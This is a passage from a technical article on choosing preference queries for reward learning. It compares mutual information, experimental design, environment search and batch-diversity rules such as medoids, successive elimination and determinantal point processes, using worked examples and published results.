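Volume removal and entropy give the top three rows equal scores. Variance and mutual information distinguish those rows, but they rank the bottom two in opposite orders. Variance is higher for 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 because those predictions are further apart. Mutual information is higher for 0.01, 0.01 and 0.31 because a surprising answer would nearly rule out two of the ensemble's members. If the labeller chose A, to which the ensemble assigns an 11% probability, the probability that each of those two members is correct would fall from 33% to 3%.

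*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) defines disagreement as the variance of the members' votes, ignoring how confident they are. Predictions of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 then get the same score as 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, since both are votes of two to one, although their mutual information is 0.0003 and 0.48 bits respectively. Variance based on votes can therefore rank pairs of nearly identical trajectories highly.

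### Uncertainty that more labels can reduce

Rearranging the formula for mutual information splits the uncertainty about an answer into two parts:

H(p̄) = mutual information + average of H(pᵢ)

Mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which reward model is right, which more labels would reduce. The average of H(pᵢ) measures aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the labeller's answer that would remain even if the right model were known. When all three members predict 0.5, the 1 bit of uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. With predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, about 0.35 bits are epistemic and 0.65 are aleatoric. Entropy sampling adds the two, so it can select comparisons for which the labeller's answer is close to random.

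The split depends on how much noise the model assumes. Suppose one ensemble member scores A 0.1 higher than B, and another scores it 0.1 lower. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, they predict that a labeller will prefer A with probability 0.525 and 0.475 respectively, so the query is expected to provide only 0.002 bits of information. If the model instead multiplies every score by 50, because it assumes that labellers almost never make mistakes, the probabilities become 0.993 and 0.007, and the same query is expected to provide 0.94 bits. Selecting queries by mutual information therefore avoids nearly identical pairs only if the model assumes a realistic amount of noise. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is limited by how accurately it models the person answering.

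The ensemble's members may also all predict 0.5 because none has learned anything about a certain behaviour. The formula then attributes their uncertainty to randomness in the labeller, although a few answers might resolve it.

### Tracking uncertainty in a neural network

Sampling from a belief is manageable when w contains only a few weights, but a neural network has thousands of parameters. Researchers often train an ensemble instead, or use dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network so that it gives varying predictions. Zhou and Biyik developed an alternative called PreferenceEKF, which tracks uncertainty along only 200 directions in the space of possible parameters. It has five steps:

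1. Train the network on eight answered queries for 420 steps. After the first 20 steps, save its parameters at every other step, which gives 200 snapshots.
2. Find the main directions in which the snapshots vary. A list of 200 numbers, z, then describes a complete network, through the formula θ = Az + θ\*. Here θ is the full set of parameters, A holds the directions, and θ\* is the final snapshot.
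3. Store a best guess for z and a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each number is and how the uncertainties are related.
4. Draw 100 values of z, convert each into a network, and ask the query with the highest mutual information.
5. Compare the answer with the predicted probability and update the best guess and the covariance matrix. This step uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard method in robotics for estimating something hidden from noisy measurements.

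The small number of directions makes the covariance matrix manageable. The test networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 connections between them. A covariance matrix for just these connections would have nearly 17 million entries, while the matrix for z has 40,000.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated tasks with walking robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each method could ask 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs, and the simulated labeller gave the wrong answer roughly 5% to 15% of the time. The researchers measured how much probability the reward models gave to the answers on 3,000 other pairs, and summarised progress over the 60 queries in a single number. They compared choosing queries by mutual information with choosing them at random:

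| How the method represents uncertainty | Gain over random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's parameters | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

Choosing queries rather than drawing them at random helped the ensemble most, but made no significant difference to PreferenceEKF. PreferenceEKF still beat the ensemble by 0.05 when both chose their queries by mutual information. It also did well with random queries, so most of its advantage seems to come from how it learns from each answer. It ran in about 12 minutes, roughly a fifth of the ensemble's time, partly because it did not retrain on old answers.

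The better predictions did not lead to clearly better behaviour. Policies trained with the five methods' reward models performed similarly to one another, and about as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. PreferenceEKF was also sensitive to its noise settings. Its Gaussian belief suits the preferences of one person, and none of the methods did well on labels from a crowd.

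### Do ensembles disagree where they are wrong?

Selecting queries by ensemble variance makes sense only if disagreement is a sign of error. If one member predicts 0.1 and another predicts 0.9, at least one of them is wrong, but their average of 0.5 is still correct if the labeller has no preference.

Agreement is much weaker evidence. The ensemble members train on the same answers and usually have the same structure and inputs, so they can make the same mistake. If labellers dislike a noise the robot's motors make, but the inputs contain no information about sound, every member may confidently predict the wrong answer. The variance of their predictions will then be close to zero, and a selection rule based on it will pass over the queries that could expose the error.

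A direct test would check whether the ensemble makes more mistakes on unseen queries where its members disagree more. Zhou and Biyik's experiments provide only indirect evidence. Their ensemble learned faster when queries were chosen by mutual information, which would be unlikely if disagreement among its members were meaningless. The same formula did not help with dropout, so differences between predictions are not always useful.

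When Zhou and Biyik scored queries by the variance of the votes or by entropy instead of mutual information, PreferenceEKF and the method that samples the last layer did no better than with random queries. Across all the methods, mutual information worked best, followed by disagreement and then entropy.

Five networks may also be too few to represent the belief well. In a smaller experiment with three runs, increasing the ensemble from 5 to 100 networks raised the average log-likelihood on unseen queries from −0.52 to −0.31. Predicting ½ for every pair would score −0.69. PreferenceEKF reached −0.22 with only five samples, so the quality of the samples matters as well as their number.

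Zhou and Biyik also measured calibration on a simulated walking task. A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error, while the ensemble did best on the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between predictions and answers. But an ensemble can be well calibrated overall even if its members agree on the queries it gets wrong. And a label may not help even when the model is really uncertain, as Karamcheti and colleagues found with questions about pictures.

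### Experimental design

Statisticians have studied a similar problem for decades under the name of experimental design, which is about choosing the most useful measurements before taking them. Several researchers have applied their methods to comparisons. A common choice is D-optimal design, which adds up the feature differences ψ of all the queries in a matrix:

V = λI + Σ ψψᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small starting value. The determinant of V is large when the queries cover every feature well, so the rule picks the query that increases it most. Suppose there are two features and V has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because most queries so far have differed in speed and hardly any in smoothness. The determinant is 10. Another query that differs by 1 in speed would raise it to 11, while one that differs by 1 in smoothness would raise it to 20, so the rule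 picks the smoothness query.

This version doesn't use the labeller's answers, so a program can choose many queries before asking any of them. Identical trajectories add nothing to V. But large differences increase the determinant most, even when the answer is obvious.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) combines D-optimal design with random exploration. Its algorithm randomly samples reward weights near its current estimate, trains a policy on them, and pairs a trajectory from that policy with one from a reference policy. It collects unlabelled pairs until labelling them all would increase the determinant of the information matrix by a set factor. It then selects the most useful pairs one by one until the determinant reaches the value that labelling every pair once would have given. Several people can label the selected pairs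 at the same time.

The researchers prove a limit on the algorithm's regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always using the best policy. Over T rounds, this limit grows roughly in proportion to √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles it. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of T. The researchers don't prove that the algorithm needs fewer queries, and they cite an earlier result that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of queries proportional to T to keep regret this low.

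The researchers tested the algorithm on balancing a pole on a simulated cart, with a simulated labeller. Over ten runs, the version with D-optimal selection earned the highest reward and used far fewer queries than the versions without it. They acknowledge that more complex tasks and real human answers would be a stronger test.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that standard designs aim at the wrong target. Designs such as D-optimal and G-optimal try to estimate the reward accurately, and G-optimal design does this by reducing the largest uncertainty about any pair. To predict which option a labeller will prefer, however, a model needs to know only whether the difference in score is above or below zero. Suppose it has these estimates for three pairs:

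| Pair | Estimated difference in score | Margin of error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 |
| Z | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.09 |

Choosing the pair with the widest range would select X, although the labeller clearly prefers the first option. Choosing the pair with the smallest estimated difference would select Z, although its range is also entirely above zero. Zhao and Jun instead subtract the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error and choose the pair with the highest result. This gives −1 for X, 0.3 for Y and −0.01 for Z, so they choose Y, the only pair whose order is still in doubt.

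They prove that the advantage over a G-optimal rule can be large. In their example, d pairs each test a different feature. The difference in score is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the G-optimal rule needs d/ε² labels, while theirs needs d + 1/ε². With 100 features and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200. The G-optimal rule needs more because it collects about as many labels for each easy pair as for the hard one.

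A more complex version of the method comes with a general guarantee on the number of labels needed to order every pair correctly. The main term depends on the hardest pair:

ρ\* = smallest achievable value of the maximum, over all pairs, of (variance of the estimated difference) / (true difference)²

Halving the smallest difference can therefore quadruple the number of labels. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit on the number of labels that any reliable method needs. If no true difference exceeds 5, ρ\* is at most about 19 times the matching term in that limit, which restricts how much the method can be improved. To keep its guarantee, the method must ask all the queries from its main rounds a second time, because its formula for the margin of error is valid only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of queries.

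Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on a public dataset from Anthropic in which people compared answers from language models. They used a fixed language model to turn the text into vectors and trained only a linear reward model on top. Over 50 runs with batches of 50 queries, their rule predicted unseen preferences more accurately than five other selection methods, including random choice. D-optimal design improved quickly and then slowed down, while choosing the smallest estimated difference started slowly and nearly caught up.

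The reward models also picked the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models judged the results. Both judges favoured the new rule, although some differences were within the margin of error.

Mutual information gives low scores to near ties, while Zhao and Jun's approach gives them the most labels, because the methods have different goals. Selecting by mutual information is meant to learn as much as possible about the reward function from each answer, and an almost random answer reveals little about it. Zhao and Jun want to order every pair correctly, and near ties are the hardest to order. If the reward model will only be used to train a policy, getting a near tie wrong usually does little harm, so collecting many labels for it may be wasteful.

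### Choosing the environment as well as the pair

Even the best pair of trajectories teaches the reward model little if the environment doesn't let them differ in what matters to the user. A delivery robot on a map with only paved roads cannot learn whether its user minds it crossing grass, because no two routes differ in the amount of grass. Sadigh and colleagues had already noted that the learned reward depends strongly on the environments used in training. Bıyık and Sadigh's version of the method searches over the starting positions and the movements of other cars as well as the two trajectories.

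Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, extend this idea to the layout of the environment. Their system runs one search inside another. The outer search proposes an environment, such as a map with different road surfaces. The inner search then looks for the best pair of trajectories in it:

1. Draw many sets of reward weights from the current belief.
2. Keep a few that point in very different directions.
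3. Find the best trajectory for each set, as if those weights were correct.
4. Calculate the mutual information of every pair of these trajectories and keep the highest.

The outer search uses Bayesian optimisation to predict, from the environments tried so far, which new one is likely to give a better query. The inner search resembles the method Katz and colleagues used for driving queries.

Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users in each of three tasks. They measured accuracy as the correlation between true and learned rewards:

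| Task | What the system could change | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | Wind strength | 0.998 |
| Carrying coffee across a cluttered table | Positions of the objects | 0.979 |
| Delivering food through streets | Road surfaces | 0.906 |

CRED passed 0.95 within 4 queries for the lander and within 10 for the table. It had the highest final accuracy on all three tasks. One of the methods it beat used mutual information to choose among random trajectories in a fixed environment. Another showed variations on the behaviour that currently seemed best, and it levelled off at about 0.6.

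Both searches contributed to accuracy, which was lower or rose more slowly when the researchers removed either one. Random environments generally did worse than those CRED chose, except in the delivery task. There, random trajectories in random environments were competitive, partly because they did not have to reach the destination and so covered a wider range of features.

The researchers then ran a study with 25 people, who answered six queries per task with each method. The median correlation for the table task was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with random trajectories in random environments, and 0.51 with variations on the current best behaviour. For the delivery task, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. All of CRED's advantages in accuracy were statistically significant except the one between 0.97 and 0.75. People also found CRED's queries easier to answer.

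The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so they could compare the learned rewards with a known answer. The study therefore shows how well CRED recovers an assigned preference, which may be simpler and more consistent than what people want from their own robots. CRED also needs a simulator that can change the environment, and it must plan several new trajectories for each environment it considers. Tung and colleagues list the amount of computation this takes as a limitation and suggest evaluating many environments in parallel.

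## Choosing one representative per cluster

The acquisition functions in the previous section score one query at a time, but many systems send queries in batches. Otherwise, labellers would have to wait after every answer while the program updates its reward estimate and searches for the next query. Batches also let several people answer at once. However, as Biyik and colleagues explain, the program has to choose the whole batch before it receives any answers. A batch therefore usually improves the reward model less than the same number of queries chosen one by one.

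### Why the top ten queries can be ten versions of one question

Greedy selection, the simplest way to fill a batch of ten, takes the ten queries with the highest scores. A small change to a trajectory hardly changes a query's mutual information, so queries that resemble the best one score almost as highly. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) warn in *APReL*, which describes a software library for learning rewards from comparisons, that greedy selection produces nearly identical queries. Most of them become redundant once the user has answered one.

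The previous section used an ensemble whose three members predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for a query, which gives the query a score of 0.35 bits. A second copy of that query would still add 0.22 bits on average, because the model assumes that labellers make mistakes and a repeat helps to catch them. Another query, for which the same members predict 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, also scores 0.35 bits on its own, but it would add 0.32 bits after the first query, almost 50% more than the copy. Greedy selection cannot distinguish the copy from the new query, because their individual scores are equal.

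Ideally, a program would calculate the mutual information of every possible batch as a whole and choose the best. Biyik and colleagues show why this is impractical. Even after narrowing the pool to 200 queries, the program would have about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ possible batches of 10 to check, which would take about 700 years at a million batches a second. Each check is also slow, because ten queries have 1,024 possible combinations of answers.

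As a shortcut, the researchers' program draws 500,000 random pairs of trajectories, scores each pair by mutual information and keeps the 200 with the highest scores. It then chooses 10 of these with a quick rule that favours variety. Without the cut to 200, the rule could waste queries on unusual pairs whose answers the model can already predict.

### Measuring the distance between two queries

A rule that favours variety needs a measure of distance between queries, each of which contains two trajectories. Biyik and colleagues represent each query by ψ, the difference between the feature vectors of its trajectories. Suppose the features are a car's average speed in metres per second and its average distance from the centre of the lane in metres. A query that compares (22, 0.5) with (20, 0.2) has the vector (2, 0.3). A query that compares (32, 0.4) with (30, 0.1) has the same vector, so the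 distance between the two queries is zero, even though both cars in the second query are much faster. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the answers to both queries give the same information, so a batch doesn't need both. A labeller might mind an extra 2 metres per second more at high speed, but a linear reward model with these features could not represent that preference.

Reversing the order of the trajectories changes the sign of ψ. The question stays the same, but its vector changes from (2, 0.3) to (−2, −0.3), so a clustering program would treat the two versions as very different. Putting every pair in a consistent order, such as the faster car first, avoids most of this problem.

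### How k-means and k-medoids work

Clustering puts similar queries into groups, so that the program can take one query from each. K-means is the best-known method:

1. Choose k starting points as centres.
2. Assign each query to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it. This average is the centroid.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no query changes cluster.

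K-medoids uses real queries as centres:

1. Choose k queries as the starting medoids.
2. Assign each query to its nearest medoid.
3. In each cluster, find the query with the smallest total distance to the others and make it the new medoid.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the medoids stop changing.

K-means needs vectors that it can average, whereas k-medoids needs only a table of distances. K-medoids can therefore work with dynamic time warping, which gives distances but no coordinates. It is usually slower than k-means, although fast approximations exist.

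Designers can choose k freely in some applications. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes an agent that clusters the states it might ask a person about. The researchers tried two and three clusters in three tasks, and three and five in a fourth. More clusters divide the states more finely, so the person gives feedback on a more varied set. But when each cluster supplies one comparison to a batch, k has to equal the batch size. A batch of ten needs ten clusters, even if the queries fall naturally into four groups.

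### Why a centroid may match no real query

The centroid of the vectors (2, 0.3) and (−2, −0.3) is their average, (0, 0), which describes a pair of trajectories with identical features and would teach the model nothing. More generally, Biyik and colleagues point out that there may be no pair of feasible trajectories that produces the centroid's vector. Even if there is one, it may not be among the 200 high-scoring queries, so it may have much less mutual information.

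Simulated labellers can sometimes answer questions about averages. In an experiment on descriptive feedback, Metz and colleagues used k-means to cluster all the recorded pairs of states and actions. For each cluster, they averaged the states, the actions and a measure of how good each action was, and used the result as one piece of feedback about the whole region. This works because a program can average the scores as easily as the states, whereas a person would need to see a real movement.

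The representative can be the cluster's medoid or, with k-means, the real query nearest to the centroid. *Improving greedy core-set configurations for active learning with uncertainty-scaled distances* (2022) includes the k-means method in a comparison of ways to choose representative examples. The two methods can choose different queries from the same cluster.

### A worked example

Suppose seven queries have survived the first cut and the program must choose two. The scores are invented:

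| Query | Vector ψ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0.1) | 0.95 |
| B | (0.1, 0) | 0.94 |
| C | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.93 |
| D | (1, 0) | 0.70 |
| E | (1.2, 0.1) | 0.68 |
| G | (1.1, 0.3) | 0.66 |
| F | (5, 5) | 0.60 |

A, B and C are almost the same question. D, E and G form another group, and F is more than 6 away from everything else. Greedy selection picks A and B, which are only 0.14 apart.

K-means can start with A and D as centres. A, B and C are nearest to A, while D, E, F and G are nearest to D. The centroids of these clusters are (0.07, 0.07) and (2.08, 1.35). The second centroid is far from D, E and G because the average includes F. Those three are now closer to the first centroid, so they switch clusters and leave F in a cluster by itself. The new centroids are (0.58, 0.1) and (5, 5), and no query changes cluster again.

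K-means is designed to minimise the total squared distance between queries and their centroids. Giving F its own cluster reduces this total from 29.3 to 1.7, so the method puts two quite different questions in the other cluster. No query lies at that cluster's centroid, (0.58, 0.1). The nearest is D, at a distance of 0.43, followed by C at 0.48, so the program selects D and F.

The medoid of the large cluster is C, because its distances to the other five queries add up to 3.23, compared with 3.35 for D. K-medoids therefore selects C and F if it finds the best solution. The simple version above can stop at a worse solution. If it starts with A and D, it stops at C and G, with a total distance of 6.85 instead of 3.23. Running it from several starting points makes this less likely.

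If the program removes F before clustering, k-means puts A, B and C in one cluster and D, E and G in the other, the same two groups that are visible in the table. The queries nearest the centroids are C and E, which are also the medoids.

### What is lost if F was the only crash

Whether C and E are a better batch than D and F, as they appear to be, depends on what F is. Suppose the two features are travel time and contact force, and F is the only query in which one of the robots crashes. For a labeller who cares only about contact force, the weight on that feature could be −1, meaning that force is bad, or +1, meaning that it is good. A model with a weight of −1 gives the first trajectory in F a 0.7% chance of being chosen, and a model with a weight of +1 gives it 99.3%, so one answer would almost settle which weight is right. For both C and E, the probabilities are 47.5% and 52.5%, so the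 answers would be close to coin tosses under either weight.

People disagree about crashes. Biyik and colleagues collected driving preferences from ten people who used a simulator. One of them preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another thought some collisions were near misses and acceptable for the sake of speed. A program that discarded crashes because they were unusual could not have learned these differences.

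If F is a real crash and not a corrupted recording, a larger batch may solve the problem. With k = 3, the best clustering puts F and the two ordinary groups in separate clusters, and the program selects C, E and F. A single outlier takes one place in a batch of ten, but ten outliers scattered in different directions could take nearly the whole batch, so a cleaning rule matters more when the pool contains many bad recordings.

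### Boundary medoids

Bıyık and Sadigh noticed that medoids could be farther apart, since each lies in the middle of its cluster. Their boundary method first finds the convex hull of the high-scoring queries, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions, the hull looks like a rubber band stretched around the points. The method discards every query inside the hull and runs k-medoids on the rest.

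In the example, A, B, D, E and F lie on the hull, while C and G are inside it. K-medoids then selects D and F. The method spreads the batch out, but its first step always keeps the most extreme query. According to the 2021 APReL paper, the method works only if each query has a position in Euclidean space, and finding the hull efficiently may not always be possible.

### Successive elimination

None of the clustering methods looks at the scores again once the pool has shrunk to 200. Bıyık and Sadigh's successive elimination uses them at every step:

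1. Find the two remaining queries that are closest together.
2. Remove the one with the lower score.
3. Repeat until only k queries remain.

In the example, C is 0.1 from both A and B and scores lower than either, so the program removes it first. It removes B next because B is close to A and scores slightly lower. It then removes E and G in favor of D, whichever of the tied pairs it considers first. That leaves A, D and F. A and D are the closest pair, so the program removes D, and the batch is A and F.

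Successive elimination always keeps the best query in the pool, because it removes a query only when a better one is nearby. K-medoids doesn't guarantee this, and in the example it replaced A with C. However, successive elimination still keeps F despite its low score, because an isolated query isn't part of the closest pair until late in the process.

### Greedy k-centre coverage

Another approach tries to choose a batch that leaves no query far from it. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) describes this approach for choosing which images people should label. It treats the choice as a k-centre problem, which is to choose k points so that the largest distance from any point to its nearest chosen point, called the radius, is as small as possible.

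Finding the best set of points is hard, so programs often use a greedy method. It starts with the points that already have labels, or with any point if there are none, and repeatedly adds the point furthest from everything chosen so far. The resulting radius is at most twice the smallest possible one. If the program starts with A, it next adds F, which is 7 away. The radius is then 1.2, the distance from A to E. The best choice, D and F, has a radius of about 1.0.

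This rule selects extreme examples. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows this with photographs. The method first chose unusual images, such as overexposed pictures and birds hidden behind bushes. When the researchers added corrupted images, it chose noisy and blurry ones. Performance was about equally poor with and without the corruption, because the original images already contained enough outliers to fill a small batch.

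A more complex version of Sener and Savarese's method allows for outliers by leaving up to a set number of points uncovered. If one point in the example can be left uncovered, the method leaves out F and can choose C and E, which reduces the radius to 0.22. But it selects the points to leave uncovered by distance alone, so it would treat the only crash the same way as a broken recording.

Choosing a varied set of pairs does not always help, even after a cut by score. Lee and colleagues tested greedy k-centre coverage on preference queries for a simulated four-legged robot, selecting from a random pool of pairs. Over ten runs, it did no better than choosing pairs at random, and it made selection slower. Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement or entropy gave better results. These two methods also did better than a hybrid that first kept the most uncertain pairs and then chose a varied subset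 of those, much as Biyik and colleagues do.

### Determinantal point processes

Successive elimination compares queries two at a time. A determinantal point process (DPP) instead assigns a probability to every possible batch, favoring batches that combine good scores with variety. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019) argues that this balances scores and variety in a more principled way than earlier rules of thumb.

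The method starts by measuring the similarity between each pair of queries i and j:

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If σ is 1, identical queries have a similarity of 1, queries that are 1 apart have a similarity of 0.61, and queries that are 3 apart have a similarity of 0.01. The method then combines similarity with the scores q in a table called the kernel:

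Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ^γ × Sᵢⱼ × qⱼ^γ

The number γ controls how much the scores count. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of the kernel that belongs to its queries. For a batch of two, this determinant is:

(qᵢ × qⱼ)^(2γ) × (1 − Sᵢⱼ²)

The first factor increases with the queries' scores, and the second is zero when the two queries are identical. For larger batches, the determinant is the squared volume of a shape whose sides are vectors, one for each query. A side is longer when its query scores higher, and the angle between two sides is wider when their queries are less similar. If two sides point in the same direction, the shape is flat and its volume is zero.

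Finding the most probable batch exactly is too slow, so Biyik and colleagues build it greedily. They start with the highest-scoring query and keep adding the query that makes the determinant largest. In the example, the program starts with A. With σ = 1, the determinants for some possible partners are:

| γ | B | D | E | F | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.636 | 0.763 | 1.000 | F |
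| 1 | 0.016 | 0.281 | 0.318 | 0.325 | F |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.124 | 0.133 | 0.106 | E |
| 6 | 0.0051 | 0.0048 | 0.0040 | 0.0012 | B |

When γ is 0, the scores have no effect and the program picks the most distant query. (The table still starts with A for comparison, although the method would then have no reason to.) When γ is 6, the program picks A and B, as greedy selection does. When γ is 2, it picks A and E, one query from each ordinary group, without anyone removing F. Similarity can't fall below zero, so distance helps a query only up to a point. F is almost six times as far from A as E is, but this raises the second factor only from 0.76 to 1, and F's lower score can cancel that gain.

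The best value of γ varies between tasks. In the 2019 experiments, the researchers tuned γ on 100 simulated reward functions for each task. The best value was 1 for a simple mathematical system and for a robot that tosses objects, 4 for a robot arm that reaches for an object, and 0 for driving. For driving, once the program had kept the 200 highest-scoring queries out of 100,000, giving further weight to their scores did not help. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers fixed γ at 1 and used a formula to set σ.

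The greedy method doesn't always find the most probable batch. Bıyık, Anari and colleagues also developed an algorithm with a better theoretical guarantee. In a test with 200 random points, it did at least as well as the greedy method in 93% of runs with batches of 3 and in 97% with batches of 20. They still used the greedy method for reward learning, because the other algorithm takes much longer with large batches.

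The table below compares the rules on the seven queries. The DPP uses γ = 1 and σ = 1, and k-centre coverage starts with A.

| Rule | All seven queries | After removing F |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | A, B | A, B |
| Query nearest the k-means centre | D, F | C, E |
| Medoids | C, F | C, E |
| Boundary medoids | D, F | A or B, and E |
| Successive elimination | A, F | A, D |
| Greedy k-centre coverage | A, F | A, E |
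| DPP | A, F | A, E |

Every rule that favours variety uses half of this small batch for F. For the other half, successive elimination, k-centre coverage and the DPP select the highest-scoring query, but most of the clustering methods do not.

### How the rules compared in simulation

In 2024, Biyik and colleagues tested six ways of choosing a batch of queries on five simulated tasks: reaching with a robot arm, driving, tossing an object, landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and swimming. For each task, they generated 100 random reward functions and a pool of 500,000 queries from random actions. The simulated labellers never made mistakes. Each method selected six batches of ten queries, or nine batches on Lunar Lander, which has more features and is harder to learn.

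After each batch, the researchers measured alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the estimated weights. Alignment is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers compared the methods by the area under the alignment curve, which is larger when a method learns quickly and ends with a good estimate.

| Rank | Method | Main result |
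|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPP | Beat all the others on every task except Lunar Lander |
| 2 | Successive elimination | Did best on Lunar Lander |
| 3 | Simulated annealing | Matched successive elimination on driving and lost to it elsewhere |
| 4 | Boundary medoids | Beat simulated annealing on swimming only |
| 5 | Medoids | Beat greedy selection except on Lunar Lander, where they were level |
| 6 | Greedy selection | Never beat another method |

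Simulated annealing searches for a good batch by making random changes, sometimes accepting a worse batch early on so it doesn't get stuck. It was the only method that tried to maximise the mutual information of the whole batch directly. The researchers gave it only as much time as their slowest method, so it could check only a tiny fraction of the possible batches. It came third, which shows that a good rule of thumb can beat a short search for the batch with the highest mutual information, though a longer search might have done better.

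The DPP may have done worse on Lunar Lander because of its settings. The researchers used γ = 1 for every task, although their earlier tuning had produced values from 0 to 4. Their formula for σ also assumes that points are spread evenly over a cube, which may suit some sets of queries better than others. Successive elimination avoids this risk because it has neither setting.

The statistical tests show that the differences were consistent across reward functions, but not how large they were, since a method can win by a small margin almost every time. Correct answers also make redundancy more wasteful, because there are no mistakes for a repeated question to correct. If labellers made mistakes, the gap between greedy selection and the other rules might be smaller.

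### Why plain medoids came fifth

Choosing one typical query, or medoid, from each cluster beat only greedy selection. Part of the reason is that medoids lie in the middle of their clusters, so those from neighbouring clusters can be fairly close together. Boundary medoids beat plain medoids on all five tasks. Both methods use the same clustering algorithm and ignore the scores, so the wider spacing of boundary medoids is the most likely explanation.

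K-medoids probably also favours crowded areas, because it minimises the total distance between queries and their medoids. A hundred queries that are each 0.1 from their medoid add 10 to the total, as much as five queries that are each 2 away. If most of the 200 best queries are versions of one question, the algorithm may split them into several clusters and so select several of them. Successive elimination and the DPP give no extra weight to crowded areas, because they depend only on how similar the chosen queries are to each other.

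Plain medoids also ignore differences in score within a cluster. The comparison with boundary medoids and the value of γ = 0 for driving both suggest that this matters less than spacing. After a program has kept 200 queries out of hundreds of thousands, their scores may be so similar that choosing the best one in each cluster helps little. It could matter more in a smaller pool, where the scores vary more.

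Medoids did no better in the group's other experiments. In the 2018 study by Bıyık and Sadigh, successive elimination did best on a simple mathematical system, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection. Medoids were significantly better than greedy selection there, but the methods were hard to tell apart on most of the other tasks. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), Bıyık also compared methods on four tasks, scoring queries by volume removal instead of mutual information. Medoids beat greedy selection only on the tossing task. DPP selection again came first overall, although successive elimination matched it on the mathematical system. These studies share researchers, methods and several tasks, so they are not independent confirmation.

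Theory does not explain the ranking. Bıyık proves that greedy selection, successive elimination and the DPP all remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best one-at-a-time strategy, if they use k × ln(1/ε) times as many queries. With batches of k = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is about 30 times as many. The proof requires only that every batch contain the best query, and it assumes that the other nine add no information. The worst method in the experiments therefore has the same guarantee as the best, and medoids have none.

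The researchers also used successive elimination with ten people, who each answered 150 queries about driving and 150 about tossing. The learned driving became safe and sensible after about 70 queries, and the tossing became reasonable after about 100. The researchers scored these queries by volume removal and did not test a second selection rule for comparison. The study shows that the method can work with real answers, but not that varied batches beat other batches when people answer the queries.

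Smaller batches reduce redundancy because the program can use new answers sooner. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and making them larger later, because the model learns the most from the first few answers. Their main comparison used a fixed batch size, so it does not show how much increasing the size would help.

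## Comparisons that matter to the current policy

The rules in the previous section are designed to learn the whole reward function from as few answers as possible, but an agent needs only the parts that affect what it should do. If a delivery robot never goes near stairs, comparing two ways of climbing them can make its reward model more accurate without changing its behaviour.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. A small maze contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and the robot has only four moves. Two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. If it tried to reduce its uncertainty evenly, it would ask about all four foods.

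Their method keeps a set of candidate policies, each nearly optimal under some plausible reward function. It finds the two candidates whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then asks the query that should reveal the most about that difference. In one test, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a program rated clips of its movement. After 20 ratings, the method's policy fell short of the best possible total reward by 2.4 on average. The shortfall was 11.8 with random queries and 13.3 with queries chosen to reveal the most about the reward function.

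The better policy did not depend on a more accurate reward model overall, which directly supports the objection. But training the candidate policies made the method slow: it took about 40 hours on this task, while the simpler methods took two or three.

### Query-policy misalignment

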